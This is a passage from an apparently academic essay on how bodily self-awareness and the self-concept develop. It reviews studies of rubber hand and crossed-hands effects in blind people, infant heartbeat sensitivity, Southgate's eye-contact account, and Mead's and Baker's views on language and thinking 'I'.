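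Petkova, Zetterberg and Ehrsson (2012), in *Rubber Hands Feel Touch, but Not in Blind Individuals*, tried this with twelve sighted adults and ten blind adults. Half of the blind group were blind from birth, and the others had seen very poorly before losing their sight. Participants rated, from −3 to +3, how far they agreed that they had felt themselves touching their own hand. Eight of the twelve sighted participants agreed, but only one of the blind participants did, and the other nine gave the statement −3. Several called the idea absurd. After the matching strokes, the sighted participants' pointing shifted an average of 2.2 centimetres towards the rubber hand, while the blind participants' shifted only 0.1 centimetres.

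Elena Nava and her colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014, testing people blind from birth separately from people who went blind later. They also asked participants whether the rubber hand had felt like their own.

| Group | Felt they were touching their own hand | Felt the rubber hand was theirs | Pointing shifted towards the rubber hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted (13) | 11 | 10 | Yes |
| Blind later in life (12) | 2 | 1 | Yes |
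| Blind from birth (10) | 1 | 0 | No |

The blind participants did experience a different touch illusion. Anyone who crosses two fingers and touches a small ball with both tips is likely to feel two balls, as Aristotle noticed, and all eight blind people whom Nava's group tested felt two. Radziun, Korczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Are blind individuals immune to bodily illusions?*, have since repeated the rubber hand experiment with 36 blind and 36 sighted people. The blind group again showed no illusion in either their ratings or their pointing, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the absence of an effect.

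Petkova and colleagues suggest that sighted people automatically place a touch in the space around them as well as on their skin. That lets the brain treat the touch on the finger and the touch on the other hand as a single event at one place. People who have never seen much may not do this. This explains the pointing results well, but not why the people who went blind later denied the illusion so firmly, even though their pointing shifted just as much as sighted people's. Gallagher, Colzi and Sedda (2020), in *Dissociation of proprioceptive drift and feelings of ownership in the somatic rubber hand illusion*, also found that where people point and what they feel they own don't always match.

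Another possibility is that blind people can tell the rubber hand is fake, because they often read Braille and have sensitive fingertips. Everyone in the 2012 experiment wore surgical gloves, which would have hidden some of the difference. Radziun and colleagues also found no relationship between how finely people could feel and how strong their illusion was.

The two groups may also approach the questions differently, which is harder to rule out. Seth, Roseboom and colleagues (2020), in *What's up with the rubber hand illusion?*, argue that the illusion is related to people's suggestibility, and that the usual control conditions don't deal with this properly. In Nava's experiment, the sighted participants rejected even the control statements, which described things that shouldn't happen, less firmly than the blind participants did (an average of −1.9, against about −3). Perhaps the sighted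 participants were a little more willing to go along with odd suggestions, which could explain part of the gap in the ratings, though less easily the gap in pointing.

These results don't show that blind people lack a sense of their own bodies. Four of the twelve sighted participants in the 2012 experiment also denied the illusion, and nobody would conclude that they didn't feel their hands were their own. The blind participants could locate their right hand by feel as accurately as the sighted. When they called the idea that they might be touching themselves absurd, they were right, and they were relying on a sense of which hand was theirs. If anything, the sighted participants who felt the illusion were mistaken about their own bodies. Petkova and colleagues conclude only that the illusion reveals something about how sighted people come to feel that a hand is theirs, and they leave open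 how blind people do.

The difference takes more than a few hours without sight to develop. *Short-term visual deprivation boosts the flexibility of body representation* (Radziun and Ehrsson, 2018) compared 30 sighted people who wore a blindfold for two hours before the experiment with 30 who wore clear goggles. The blindfolded group felt the illusion just as strongly, and their pointing shifted more (2.6 centimetres against 1.4).

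### Crossed hands and crossed feet

A simple experiment gives better evidence that early sight changes how people locate a touch. A person closes their eyes and crosses their hands, and someone taps one hand and then very quickly the other. Most people find it harder to say which hand was tapped first than when their hands are uncrossed. The usual explanation is that the brain has trouble reconciling a touch on the left hand with its location in the space to the right.

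People who went blind later in life have the same difficulty, but people blind from birth don't. They can even do better than the sighted with their hands crossed. Doctors restored one man's sight at around the age of two, and as an adult he still showed no effect of crossing his hands. This suggests that people need sight very early in life to develop the habit of automatically placing touches in outside space.

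Begum Ali, Spence and Bremner (2015), in *Human infants' ability to perceive touch in external space develops postnatally*, looked for the start of this habit in sighted babies. They tested feet because babies don't like having their arms crossed. They attached a small vibrating device to each sole, held the baby's legs crossed or uncrossed, and noted which foot moved first after a buzz. The seventeen four-month-olds usually moved the correct foot whether or not their legs were crossed. The thirteen six-month-olds did equally well with their legs uncrossed, but no better than chance with them crossed. They also took 1.4 seconds to respond rather than 0.7.

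Older babies rarely do worse than younger ones, and this makes the result more convincing, because a general improvement in skill can't explain it. The older babies seem to have started taking account of where their feet are in the room. Begum Ali and colleagues go too far in describing the younger babies as being in a state of "tactile solipsism". A baby who can find the buzzing foot without considering where it is in space might still feel the blanket as something other than itself.

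The researchers attribute the change to visual experience, especially once babies start reaching for things at around five months. But reaching also brings new experience of touch and movement, and the researchers tested no blind babies. If they are right, blind six-month-olds should do as well with their feet crossed as sighted four-month-olds do. If blind six-month-olds did worse, sight would not be what starts the habit, though it might still be needed to keep it.

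A person without this habit may still know where things are. Blind people reach for cups and find door handles, so they must be able to relate their bodies to the space around them. The experiments show only that they don't do this automatically whenever something touches their skin. Evans held that thinking "I" requires an idea of oneself as one thing among others in space. Someone blind from birth can have that idea even if crossing their hands doesn't confuse them.

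### Does sight belong to the feeling of one's body?

In *A Multimodal Conception of Bodily Awareness*, the philosopher de Vignemont uses these findings to argue that sight is part of bodily awareness in people who can see. She starts from the fact that the receptors behind proprioception respond to stretch, tension and angle, but none of them registers how long an arm is. Yet the position of a hand depends on that length. With the joints at the same angles, a person's arms might or might not be crossed, depending on arm length and shoulder width.

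So a person who feels that their arms are crossed must be relying on a lasting representation of the size and layout of their body, as well as on current sensory signals. De Vignemont calls this representation the long-term body image, and she thinks that sight provides much of it. When people have just looked at a shrunken image of their hand, for example, two touches on a finger feel closer together. People who wear prisms that shift everything they see to one side come to feel their hand near where they see it. They can't get the old feeling back at will, even if they know about the shift.

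De Vignemont accepts that blind people feel their bodies, and claims only that people would experience their bodies differently if they were blind. She compares the role of sight with that of smell in the flavour of food. Someone with a heavy cold can still taste their dinner, but smell contributes more to flavour than the sound of the sea does, even if that sound makes oysters taste better. She thinks sight is more than an outside influence on bodily experience because, in her view, bodily experience evolved to track the body accurately and sight was selected to help it do so.

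The experiments support the claim that sight shapes how sighted people feel their bodies. The evolutionary step is less persuasive, because even if sight makes bodily experience more accurate, it doesn't follow that sight is part of what that experience is. Sight also has a drawback, since sighted people apparently come to depend on looking. In a 1972 experiment she describes, people blind from birth located parts of their bodies less accurately than sighted people with their eyes open, but more accurately than sighted people with their eyes closed.

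De Vignemont also says that people blind from birth or childhood have a partly distorted long-term body image. A 1986 study reported that their torsos seemed to them long and narrow, and their arms and hands very large. More recently, in *Stability of tactile hand space representation following sensory loss*, Giraud, Tamè and Nava (2025) touched two points on the back of the hand or on the fingers and asked people to estimate the distance between them. Sighted people make characteristic errors, such as judging a distance across the hand to be longer than the same distance along it. If sight normally keeps these errors in check, blind people should make larger ones. But the 36 blind participants, half of them blind from birth, showed the same distortions as the 36 sighted participants, so these distortions are not peculiar to blindness. The experiment didn't test how people perceive the proportions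 of the whole body, where sight may matter more.

De Vignemont's account also raises a problem about judgements such as "my legs are crossed", which are immune to misidentification only when they rest on feeling. A judgement based on a feeling that draws on sight would lose that immunity if people first had to judge that the leg they see is the leg they feel. She replies that the brain combines sight and feeling before the person judges anything. People feel the rubber hand illusion before they come to think of the hand as resembling their own. Her reply seems plausible for sighted people. The problem doesn't arise for people blind from birth, because they have no sight of the leg to combine with the feeling.

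### Counting heartbeats

Blind people may compensate for the lack of sight by making more use of the body's own senses, and several recent studies suggest that this extends to interoception. Radziun (2023) reports in her doctoral thesis, *Body perception and brain plasticity in blind and sighted individuals*, that blind people were significantly better than sighted people at perceiving their heartbeats. The participants, 36 in each group, silently counted their heartbeats without taking their pulse, and the researchers compared the count with a recording. Someone who counts 30 heartbeats when there were 40 scores 0.75. In another of her experiments, two hours of blindfolding didn't improve sighted people's heartbeat perception, so this advantage too seems to be an effect of long-term blindness.

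Stroh, Radziun and colleagues (2024), in *Blind individuals' enhanced ability to sense their own heartbeat*, compared 23 people blind from birth with 23 sighted people. The blind group scored an average of 0.74 for sensing their heartbeat, and the sighted group 0.62. Blind participants who scored higher also tended to have a thicker occipital cortex, the region at the back of the brain that mainly processes sight in sighted people. The study doesn't independently confirm the earlier one, because 22 of the 23 blind participants took part in both.

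Another reason for caution is that the researchers excluded two further blind participants who scored extremely low (−0.13 and −1.18), under a rule they had set in advance. Including them would have brought the blind group's average to about 0.63, almost the same as the sighted group's. The researchers compared ranks, which are less sensitive to extreme scores than averages are, but the advantage clearly doesn't extend to every blind person.

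The task is also open to criticism. *Interoceptive abilities facilitate taking another's spatial perspective* explains that people can do well by estimating how much time has passed and knowing roughly how fast a heart beats. They may also feel their pulse against the device that records it. In the 2024 study that device was on the left index finger, and twelve of the 23 blind participants read Braille with their left hand. The researchers took care not to fit it too tightly, but a practised Braille reader might still feel a pulse there that other people would miss. In the main alternative task, people judge whether their heartbeats coincide with a series of tones. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that this wouldn't have suited the study because blind people combine information from the senses differently from sighted people.

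Even if blind people do sense their heartbeats better, they may not have a stronger sense of self. The blind group in the 2024 study wasn't significantly more confident about its counts, and didn't report paying significantly more attention to the body in daily life. In PsyPost's *Blind individuals tend to have enhanced cardiac interoception according to new research* (2023), Radziun said it is still unclear whether blindness affects how people sense their breathing or their stomach and gut. For a child, hunger and breathlessness probably matter much more than a heartbeat, which most people rarely notice.

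### Which parts of the self need sight?

People seem to need early sight to automatically place each touch in outside space, and some experience of sight to feel the illusion that a rubber hand is their own. Self-consciousness does not require sight. Blind adults know which hands are theirs and where they are, so body ownership must be able to develop through touch, movement and the other senses. At least some blind children also learn to say "I" at the usual age.

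The evidence is much thinner for the self-concept. Researchers can't tell from late pronouns, neglected dolls or an early "I" whether a blind toddler has one. Blind infants also turn less often towards the things around them, but this doesn't imply a weaker self-concept. All of these children could hear, so they could tell from voices who was speaking, where people were and how they felt, and the blind children Pérez-Pereira studied learned "I" from what they heard.

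## How could a bodily feeling become a thought about oneself?

Starting before birth, double touch and the other signals that single out a baby's body guide its movements without the baby having to think about itself. But a self-concept has to be available even when these signals are absent.

Better bodily signals wouldn't obviously close this gap. A baby with a very precise sense of where its feet are would kick more accurately, but it could do so without thinking about itself as the one kicking. Rochat describes the levels that children pass through but doesn't propose what moves them from one to the next. Southgate considers this the biggest open question about what is unique in human self-awareness, and in November 2026 she proposed an answer. Her proposal relies heavily on eye contact, which makes it hard to apply to blind children, but it is unusually explicit about each step.

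### From a heartbeat to "me"

Southgate builds on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's idea of feeling states. The body regulates its heart, temperature and energy mostly without anyone noticing, and the brain turns some of this activity into feelings. For Damasio, a feeling is always about the creature that has it, because it maps the state of that creature's body. Self-awareness begins when the creature represents an object as having changed the feeling, for example when it connects a lurch in its chest with the dog that caused it. Southgate suggests that for human infants the most important such object is another person's gaze. Her account has five steps.

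1. Someone looks the infant in the eye, and the infant's heart rate changes.
2. The change makes the heartbeat noticeable. A steady heartbeat is always there, so the brain predicts it and the infant isn't aware of it. An unexpected change is more likely to reach awareness.
3. The brain's response to the heartbeat marks the change as belonging to the body. With experience, the infant comes to associate eye contact with this feeling.
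4. Towards the end of the first year, the infant expects anyone who is looking to be looking *at* something. When the look is directed at the infant, no target is in view, so the infant holds open a place for whatever it might be.
5. The feeling that comes with eye contact fills that place. The infant now has a concept of something that other people can look at, and that something is the infant.

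The feeling alone would give the infant only something like a minimal self, while the expectation would leave an empty place without the feeling to fill it. Southgate argues that eye contact can join the two because it brings both at once. A fetus develops inside a body that has its own heartbeat, and young babies spend hours held against one, so at first they may not have a clear signal from their own heart. Southgate thinks the process can begin properly only when babies spend more time at a distance from their caregivers. It also depends on connections growing between the front of the brain and the insula, which processes signals from inside the body.

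### What a look does to a baby's heart

There is reasonable evidence that eye contact changes infants' heart rates. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* describes a 2019 experiment by Mitsuhiko Ishikawa and Shoji Itakura in which an actor made eye contact, shivered or did neither before looking towards an object. Eye contact raised ten-month-olds' heart rates, although the infants looked at the actor's face for about as long in all three conditions.

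In *Physiological arousal explains infant gaze following in various social contexts*, Ishikawa, Senju and colleagues (2022) tested 41 infants aged six to nine months and found that a face that had reliably looked towards objects raised their heart rates, independently of eye contact. Southgate adds that baby talk and gentle touch also change heart rate. So changes in heart rate can't explain why gaze should matter more than touch. If gaze is special, it must be because infants expect it to have a target.

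It is less clear that eye contact makes the heartbeat noticeable. Adults count their heartbeats more accurately when a face on a screen looks straight at them than when it looks away. For infants, Southgate cites *Infants' interoception is associated with eye contact in dyadic social interactions* (Imafuku, Yoshimoto and Hiraki, 2023), in which 25 six-month-olds saw two squares side by side, one moving in time with the infant's own heartbeat and the other slightly faster or slower. Each infant was also filmed playing with its mother for three minutes. Infants who looked more at the out-of-time square spent more of the play session in eye contact with their mothers (a correlation of 0.52).

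This fits Southgate's account, but that account depends on the baby being looked at, and how much the mother looked at her baby did not correlate significantly with the baby's preference (0.24). Mothers looked at their babies 83 per cent of the time, so they may have differed too little to reveal a connection. The strongest correlation was with how much the mother smiled (0.59), and when the researchers allowed for smiling, the link between the infant's preference and mutual gaze was no longer significant. The correlations also can't show which way the influence runs. Imafuku and colleagues suggest the opposite direction from Southgate, with infants who are more sensitive to their hearts having mothers who smile more, which leads the infants to make more eye contact.

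### Can infants sense their own heartbeat?

Maister, Tang and Tsakiris (2017), in *Neurobehavioral evidence of interoceptive sensitivity in early infancy*, were the first to test this. They attached electrodes to five-month-olds' chests and showed them a cartoon character that bounced with a sound, either in time with the infant's heartbeat or 10 per cent faster or slower. Each trial lasted at least five seconds, and up to twenty if the infant kept looking. As in the toy experiment, a consistent preference for either kind of trial would show that the infants could tell the two apart.

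Three other teams have used versions of this test. Weijs, Daum and Lenggenhager (2023) used blinking shapes, with and without a beep, in *Cardiac interoception in infants*. Tünte, Hoehl and colleagues (2025) tested infants at three ages in Vienna in *Respiratory and cardiac interoceptive sensitivity in the first two years of life*. Cuadros, Escobar-Falla and colleagues (2026) tried it with preschool children in Colombia in *Role of Institutionalization in Interoception, Emotion Regulation, and Prosocial Behavior*.

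| Study | Age | Children | Looked longer at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tünte and colleagues | 3 months | 53 | In time (6.1 seconds against 5.3), weak evidence |
| Maister and colleagues | 5 months | 29 | Out of time (5.2 seconds against 4.2) |
| Weijs and colleagues | 5–7 months | 31 | No clear preference |
| Imafuku and colleagues | 6 months | 25 | Out of time (54.5% of looking against 45.5%) |
| Tünte and colleagues | 9 months | 52 | In time (7.0 seconds against 5.5) |
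| Tünte and colleagues | 18 months | 28 | No clear preference |
| Cuadros and colleagues | 4–6 years | 51 | No sign of telling them apart |

The opposite preferences don't strictly contradict each other, since babies sometimes prefer what is familiar and sometimes what is new. Tünte and colleagues suggest that babies prefer the familiar when a task is hard, and that their infants found this one harder because at nine and eighteen months it was one of several in a long session. But they had predicted the opposite result for these ages. Counting a preference in either direction as success also makes a chance result more likely to look like a success.

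Tünte and colleagues analysed their nine-month-olds' data in 1,024 defensible ways. About 43 per cent of these analyses showed a significant preference for the in-time character, 1.6 per cent showed the reverse, and the rest showed no significant preference. The researchers take this as support for their result, and nearly all the significant results were in the same direction. But other researchers could have made reasonable choices and reported no effect. The nine-month-olds also looked longer at a character that moved in time with their breathing, though the three-month-olds and eighteen-month-olds showed no clear preference.

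More basically, the infants may have been responding to the rhythm on the screen and not to their hearts. Donaghy, Lisi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cardiac Interoceptive Accuracy in Infancy*, note that the out-of-time character in the original experiment was sometimes faster and sometimes slower than the heart, so its speed varied more over the session. The gaps between its beats ranged from 361 to 436 milliseconds, compared with 376 to 419 for the in-time character. Infants could therefore look longer at the out-of-time character because they like variety, or at the in-time character because they like sameness, without sensing their heartbeats. Donaghy and colleagues recommend letting the heart trigger both characters and delaying one of them, so that both have the same rhythm.

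Maister and colleagues also measured the brain's small electrical response to each heartbeat, which comes about a quarter of a second later. This response was larger in infants who distinguished the characters more strongly (a correlation of 0.52 in 22 infants), which rhythm alone doesn't easily explain. But Weijs and colleagues, who also had both measures for 22 infants, found no such correlation.

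Infants probably do register something of their heartbeats, but the effect is small and the test is unreliable. Among the 20 infants Tünte and colleagues could compare at nine and eighteen months, doing well at nine months didn't clearly predict doing well at eighteen. That makes it hard to use the test to find out whether early sensitivity leads to an early self-concept. The adult evidence Southgate draws on also has problems, since Adams, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments*, judge a standard heartbeat task for adults to be a poor test. None of these teams checked Southgate's second step, which requires infants to detect their heartbeats better when someone is looking at them.

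### An own feeling and an empty place

The claim that the brain's response to heartbeats marks a feeling as one's own comes mainly from research on adults. The response grows when people think about themselves, hear their name or get ready to choose what they prefer. But adults already have a self-concept, so these changes may result from it. Southgate accepts that in adults the self-concept influences the response, as well as the other way round.

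Weijs and colleagues looked for something similar in 29 infants, who watched themselves on a screen either live or with a three-second delay. The infants' brain responses to their own heartbeats did not differ between the two conditions. This is weak evidence against Southgate's view, because the researchers recorded only about 55 to 70 usable heartbeats per condition, and because seeing oneself live on a screen is different from being looked at by someone else. *Neurophysiological dynamics of visceral signals in emotion, self and bodily consciousness*, a recent review, found only a few studies of these responses in infants.

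The evidence that infants expect looks to have targets is stronger. By eight months they show some signs of expecting an object where an adult is looking, even if they can't see one, and by about a year they will move to see what an adult is looking at behind a barrier. Nobody has shown that they search for a target when the adult is looking at *them*. An infant can crawl round a barrier to check what is there, but it can't go anywhere to find the target of a look directed at itself. It might take eye contact as a sign that a game is about to start and never wonder what the adult is looking at.

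Researchers also disagree about whether eye contact has a special role in getting infants to follow an adult's gaze. In a well-known experiment by Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra, six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object after eye contact or baby talk, but not after an attention-grabbing animation. *Is ostension any more than attention?* reports that infants followed an adult's gaze after eye contact, but also after the adult had merely shivered. In Ishikawa and Itakura's experiment, however, shivering wasn't enough. The survey *Gaze following* also reports conflicting findings. If anything that attracts attention works as well as eye contact, infants may not understand eye contact as communication.

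Timing is also a problem. Southgate says that once infants can predict how their hearts will respond to eye contact, the response will no longer make them aware of their hearts. Infants have made eye contact thousands of times by the time they expect every look to have a target. By then, the feeling that fills the empty place must come from the association with eye contact, without any noticeable change in the heart. Southgate thinks the association can produce this feeling, but she cites no experiment that tests the idea.

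Research may soon close some of these gaps. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, Southgate has funding to test whether early sensitivity to the body predicts a later self-concept, whether eye contact makes infants notice their heartbeats, and whether infants take eye contact to be about them. A fourth project compares cultures. None of the four isolates the last step, in which the bodily feeling fills the empty place.

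### Other routes from the body to the self

Southgate's main complaint about earlier accounts is that they explain how infants come to have certain feelings, but not how they acquire a concept. The complaint is largely fair, though some of those accounts were meant to explain something else.

In *On being the object of attention* (2003), Reddy argues that infants feel that they are the target of a look, and so don't need to work it out. At about two months they smile more when an adult makes eye contact than when the adult looks at their ears. Sometimes they respond coyly, with a broad smile, a turn of the head and a curving movement of the arms. By four months they call out when nobody is paying attention to them. Later in the first year they repeat whatever made people laugh, and in the second they can draw attention to things in the past, like the child who told the nanny to "show Mummy"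 the potty when the mother came home from work. Reddy concludes that infants first experience other people's attention as directed at themselves, and then gradually become aware of attention to what they do, see and remember.

This reverses the usual account, in which children form a concept of themselves before they feel self-conscious. George Herbert Mead also argued that people become objects to themselves through others, but he gave language a larger role. The obvious objection is that the early coyness only resembles embarrassment. Reddy replies that the infants' reactions are too varied to be reflexes, and that people dismiss the resemblance mainly because their theories require it.

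The variety is evidence against a reflex. But a baby might turn away because the excitement has become too much, without experiencing itself as what the adult is looking at. Reddy writes that infants perceive others as looking at "me", but that is what needs explaining. Still, her account makes the transition less mysterious, because an infant who had enjoyed, avoided and sought attention for a year would have plenty of experience to form a concept from.

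*The social biofeedback theory of parental affect-mirroring* (Gergely and Watson, 1996) proposes that infants learn to attribute emotions to themselves by seeing their parents mirror them. When a baby is upset, its parent often makes an exaggerated sad face, different enough from real sadness that the baby doesn't take the sadness to be the parent's. The baby notices that this face appears whenever the baby feels a certain way, much as adults can learn to detect changes in their bodies by watching a display. In time the baby forms a second representation of the emotion, linked to the original feeling, and can use this representation to attribute the emotion to itself.

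This account comes closest of all these to explaining how anything could stand for an inner state. It doesn't explain how the baby represents who is in that state, since a sign for sadness isn't yet a sign for the one who is sad. Babies also seem to respond to more than timing. Langfur, in *Cogitor ergo sum*, cites a finding that they smile only half as much at someone who responds at the right moments but makes no eye contact. According to *Natural Pedagogy and Emotions*, the theory assumes that infants at first represent mainly what comes from outside the body. The heartbeat studies suggest some early sensitivity to the inside too, but there could still be a bias towards the outside. Marraffa and Meini (2019), in *Forms of vitality revisited*, combine the theory with other work to explain an early bodily and emotional self-consciousness, which again falls short of a concept.

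In *Mentalizing homeostasis*, Fotopoulou and Tsakiris (2017) go further back, to the minimal self. Their opening example is a child who scrapes her knee and looks at her parent before deciding whether to cry. Infants can't feed or warm themselves, so other people's bodies help keep theirs within safe limits. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris argue that this care shapes what it feels like to be a particular infant. They also argue that theorists have relied too much on sight, speech and the sense of movement, and too little on touch, pain and signals from inside the body.

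Despite their bold wording, Fotopoulou and Tsakiris claim only that care determines the quality of an infant's feelings, not that an infant without caregivers would feel nothing. Cuadros and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. After doing jumping jacks, children in a temporary foster home tended to underestimate their heart rates, while children living with their families tended to overestimate theirs. But the groups differed in much more than how people had touched them as infants. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris still attribute the move from feeling to concept largely to later learning.

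In *Self and Others*, Musholt argues that nobody needs to represent themselves explicitly until they know that there are other subjects with their own view of the world. Likewise, a creature that knew of only one place would have no use for "here". Babies learn about other people's perspectives gradually, by turning what they can already do with others into more explicit knowledge. At 9 to 12 months they share attention with an adult without separating the adult's state of mind from their own. At 14 to 18 months they comfort someone who is upset, which requires them to recognise that the distress is the other person's. By about four they understand that people can have false beliefs.

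Musholt's account is weakest on the process itself, which Musholt takes from the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith. Karmiloff-Smith called it "representational redescription", but naming the process doesn't explain what makes it happen. Some philosophers would add that the contrast between oneself and the world comes before the contrast with other people. When a reader raised this, Musholt allowed that there might be room for it.

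### Is "what she is looking at" the same as "me"?

Even if Southgate is right that an infant connects a certain feeling with the thought "what she is looking at", it isn't obvious that this is a thought about itself *as* itself. Perry, looking into the supermarket mirror, also had a true thought about the right person. The infant seems better placed than Perry, because the feeling can come only from its own body. But the example of the crossed legs showed that this alone doesn't explain the thought "mine".

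Besides, Southgate says that the first self-concept represents something that can perceive as well as be perceived, and eye contact supplies only the second part. To know itself as more than something others look at, the infant also has to grasp that the thing its mother looks at is the one that sees the cup and wants the milk.

Southgate could answer that a mother looks at the cup, the dog, the father and the infant, but the special feeling comes only when she looks at the infant. The infant can therefore learn that one target of her gaze differs from all the rest. This is close to the contrast that Musholt requires. The two accounts seem stronger together, because Southgate proposes what the infant first puts into its concept of itself, and Musholt explains why the infant needs to distinguish itself from other people who also look and want things.

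An experiment could show whether the infant has made this connection. Suppose a ten-month-old watches an adult look at one person and then tickle them, then do the same to another. The adult then looks at the infant for the first time. If the infant braces itself before anyone has tickled it, it has put itself in the place it saw the others occupy. Infants in a control group would see the same looks without the tickling, since a stranger's stare might make any baby tense. Success would not prove that the infant could think "I", but it would show that the infant connects being looked at with what is about to happen to it and with what it does in response.

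### Growing up without eye contact

Southgate treats eye contact as the most powerful signal because it affects the heart by a known route, infants expect it to have a target, and nearly all caregivers use it. She says its absence is very rare, but it is absent from the start for a child born blind, and she cites no research on blind infants.

Her account allows for substitutes for gaze. Baby talk changes infants' heart rate, and they seem to expect it to have content, much as they expect a look to have a target. If speech can replace gaze, that could explain why some blind children learn to say "I" at the usual age. Adults blind from birth also count their heartbeats at least as well as sighted people do, so becoming aware of one's heart doesn't require years of eye contact.

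But speech doesn't fit the last two steps as neatly. When a mother looks at her baby, the baby is the target of her gaze, but when she talks to her baby about the dog, the target is the dog. A blind infant who expects speech to be about something will not discover itself that way unless it also learns that speech is addressed to someone. Hearing its name might help, as might a voice that answers whatever the infant has just done. Southgate's account therefore implies either that blind infants form a self-concept later, or that speech works as well as gaze, in which case eye contact isn't so important. We don't know which, because the usual test of a self-concept uses a mirror.

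The same problem affects the evidence from different cultures. Southgate notes that in several of the communities where children pass the mirror test later, babies also experience eye contact differently. In one study, the amount of eye contact at three months predicted success on the mirror test at 18 to 20 months. The University of Dundee's *The social construction of self* also reports that the quality of early interaction predicts which infants recognise themselves. But toddlers who are behind on the mirror test can be ahead on the trolley test, as the Zambian children were. Eye contact may therefore help children learn about their appearance without giving them a concept of themselves.

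### A child who has only touch

For a child who can neither see nor hear, touch has to replace both gaze and speech. Southgate says she knows of no data on whether infants take gentle touch to refer to anything. The closest finding she mentions is that four-month-olds, who normally remember a new face only if it has first looked at them, also remember it if someone strokes them instead. This shows that touch can prepare infants to learn about something else, but not that they expect touch to refer to something.

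Touch could help or hinder such a child in forming a concept of itself. When someone looks at an infant, the infant can't see what they are looking at, and on Southgate's account this is why it keeps a placeholder for the target. But when someone touches the infant, it feels exactly where the touch lands. This may make it easier for the infant to learn that it is the target, or it may leave the infant nothing to work out and so no reason to form the concept. Being held also brings the infant close to another person's heartbeat, which Southgate thinks can make its own harder to distinguish.

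None of these theorists sets out a prediction for a child who has only touch, but their accounts imply quite different ones.

| Account | What the child needs | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Southgate | Touch that changes the heart rate and that the child expects to have a target | A self-concept, probably a late one, or none by this route if touch never seems to have a target |
| Reddy | Hands through which the child can feel that someone is attending to them | Pleasure or coyness when the attention returns, and attempts to win it back, well before any self-concept |
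| Gergely and Watson | Hands that echo the child's feelings in an exaggerated form, through rhythm and pressure | The ability to attribute to themselves the emotions that others echo, but less readily those that others ignore |
| Fotopoulou and Tsakiris | Feeding, warmth, holding and soothing | A minimal self whose quality depends on this care, with no definite date for a self-concept |
| Musholt | Contact with people who know or want different things from the child | A self-concept that develops along with the child's understanding of other people, and is late if that is late |

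The accounts differ most clearly about a child whom people hold, feed and comfort well, but with whom they rarely share anything through touch, such as an object they explore together. For Fotopoulou and Tsakiris, this child has what a minimal self requires. Southgate and Musholt would both expect the child's self-concept to suffer, Southgate because the child lacks touches that have a target, and Musholt because the child lacks experience of other people's points of view.

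Researchers could begin with children who see and hear. In a dark, quiet room, an adult could rest a hand on a one-year-old's hand, move both hands towards a cloth and stop just short of it. If the child felt under the cloth for a hidden toy more often than after an accidental bump that moved its hand the same way, it would be treating the adult's touch as directed at something it had not yet found. For touch to replace gaze in Southgate's account, infants must be capable of this.

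## Does thinking "I" require a language?

A deaf child in a hearing family may often see her mother look at her and feel people hold and comfort her, yet reach school age without sharing a language with anyone. On most accounts of how a bodily feeling becomes a thought about oneself, these experiences are enough. Some philosophers think she still couldn't think about herself as herself, because such thoughts require words or signs. Their claim is about the self-concept and first-person thought. Hardly anyone thinks the minimal self or body ownership requires language, since babies feel hunger and double touch long before they can talk.

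### Mead on answering one's own gestures

George Herbert Mead made the classic case that thinking "I" requires language in his lectures at the University of Chicago. Charles Morris edited them, largely from students' notes, and published them after Mead's death as *Mind, Self and Society* (1934). Mead defines a self as something that can be an object to itself. A body can act intelligently without being a self in this sense. Someone running from a pursuer, for example, may be too absorbed in escaping to think of themselves at all.

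Mead doesn't think that touching one's own body explains self-consciousness. He says that one hand feels different from a table but is still just something the other hand touches, and that nobody can see or feel their whole body at once. This is too dismissive of double touch, which does distinguish a person's own body from everything else. But Mead could accept that and still ask how that person comes to think about themselves.

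In *A Behavioristic Account of the Significant Symbol* (1922), Mead explains how communication could achieve this. A hen that pecks at a worm shows her chicks where it is, and a crying child "points himself out to his mother", but neither need mean anything by it. A gesture has meaning for the one who makes it only if it prompts in them at least the beginnings of the response it prompts in others. In his lectures, he gives the example of a person who starts to make an unpleasant remark, realises it is cruel and stops. This person has reacted to their own words as the listener would have, and so has briefly seen themselves from the listener's point of view.

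The voice is especially important in this account because speakers hear their own words much as other people do. In an earlier paper, *The Mechanism of Social Consciousness*, Mead observes that babies take more interest in their own sounds than in other people's, and that children who have learned to talk will chat to themselves for hours or invent companions. He thinks that adults' silent thinking grows out of these conversations. Once a self has formed, it can survive solitary confinement, because the prisoner can still talk to himself. But Mead dismissed the possibility that a self could form outside social life, and said he knew of no behaviour other than language in which individuals become objects to themselves.

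Morris himself pointed out in 1927 that Mead's explanation is circular. To respond to my own words as you would, I must already be able to put myself in your place. Mead explains this ability by the use of symbols, but he also explains symbols by this ability. Mead could reply that the process starts with something simpler. A baby might respond to the sound of its own babbling as it responds to anyone's, without imagining another person's point of view. But Mead describes a sparrow that influences itself in this way when it hears itself sing a canary's note, and he doesn't think that birds have selves. Something more than hearing oneself is therefore needed to turn the sparrow's response into a child's.

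Mead's argument also seems to require less than a language. He allows that gestures have the same effect as speech, though to a lesser degree, if the people making them can see or feel them. A signer sees her own hands, so a deaf child with a sign language should meet his condition easily. (He thought that Helen Keller met it only once she had learned to communicate in symbols.) It is less clear whether home sign is enough. A child who invents a gesture for eating, and sees her mother bring food, can learn what response the gesture prompts. But other people may rarely use the gesture to her. Emily Carrigan and Marie Coppola found in 2017 that the mothers of adult home signers in Nicaragua understood their children's descriptions of simple events less well than did deaf American signers who had never met the home signers. If even their mothers understand them so imperfectly, home signers get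 much less of the two-way communication that Mead thought essential.

### Baker's two stages

In *Human Persons as Social Entities*, the American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker divides the first-person perspective into two stages. At the rudimentary stage, a creature is conscious and acts on purpose from its own point of view, as human infants and many other mammals do. At the robust stage, a person can conceive of themselves as themselves.

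Baker finds the clearest evidence of the robust stage in sentences that use "I" twice, such as "I am glad that I have such good friends." A dog may enjoy company, but the speaker of this sentence also attributes to herself a thought about herself. Replacing the second "I" with her name would change the thought, as in Perry's supermarket example.

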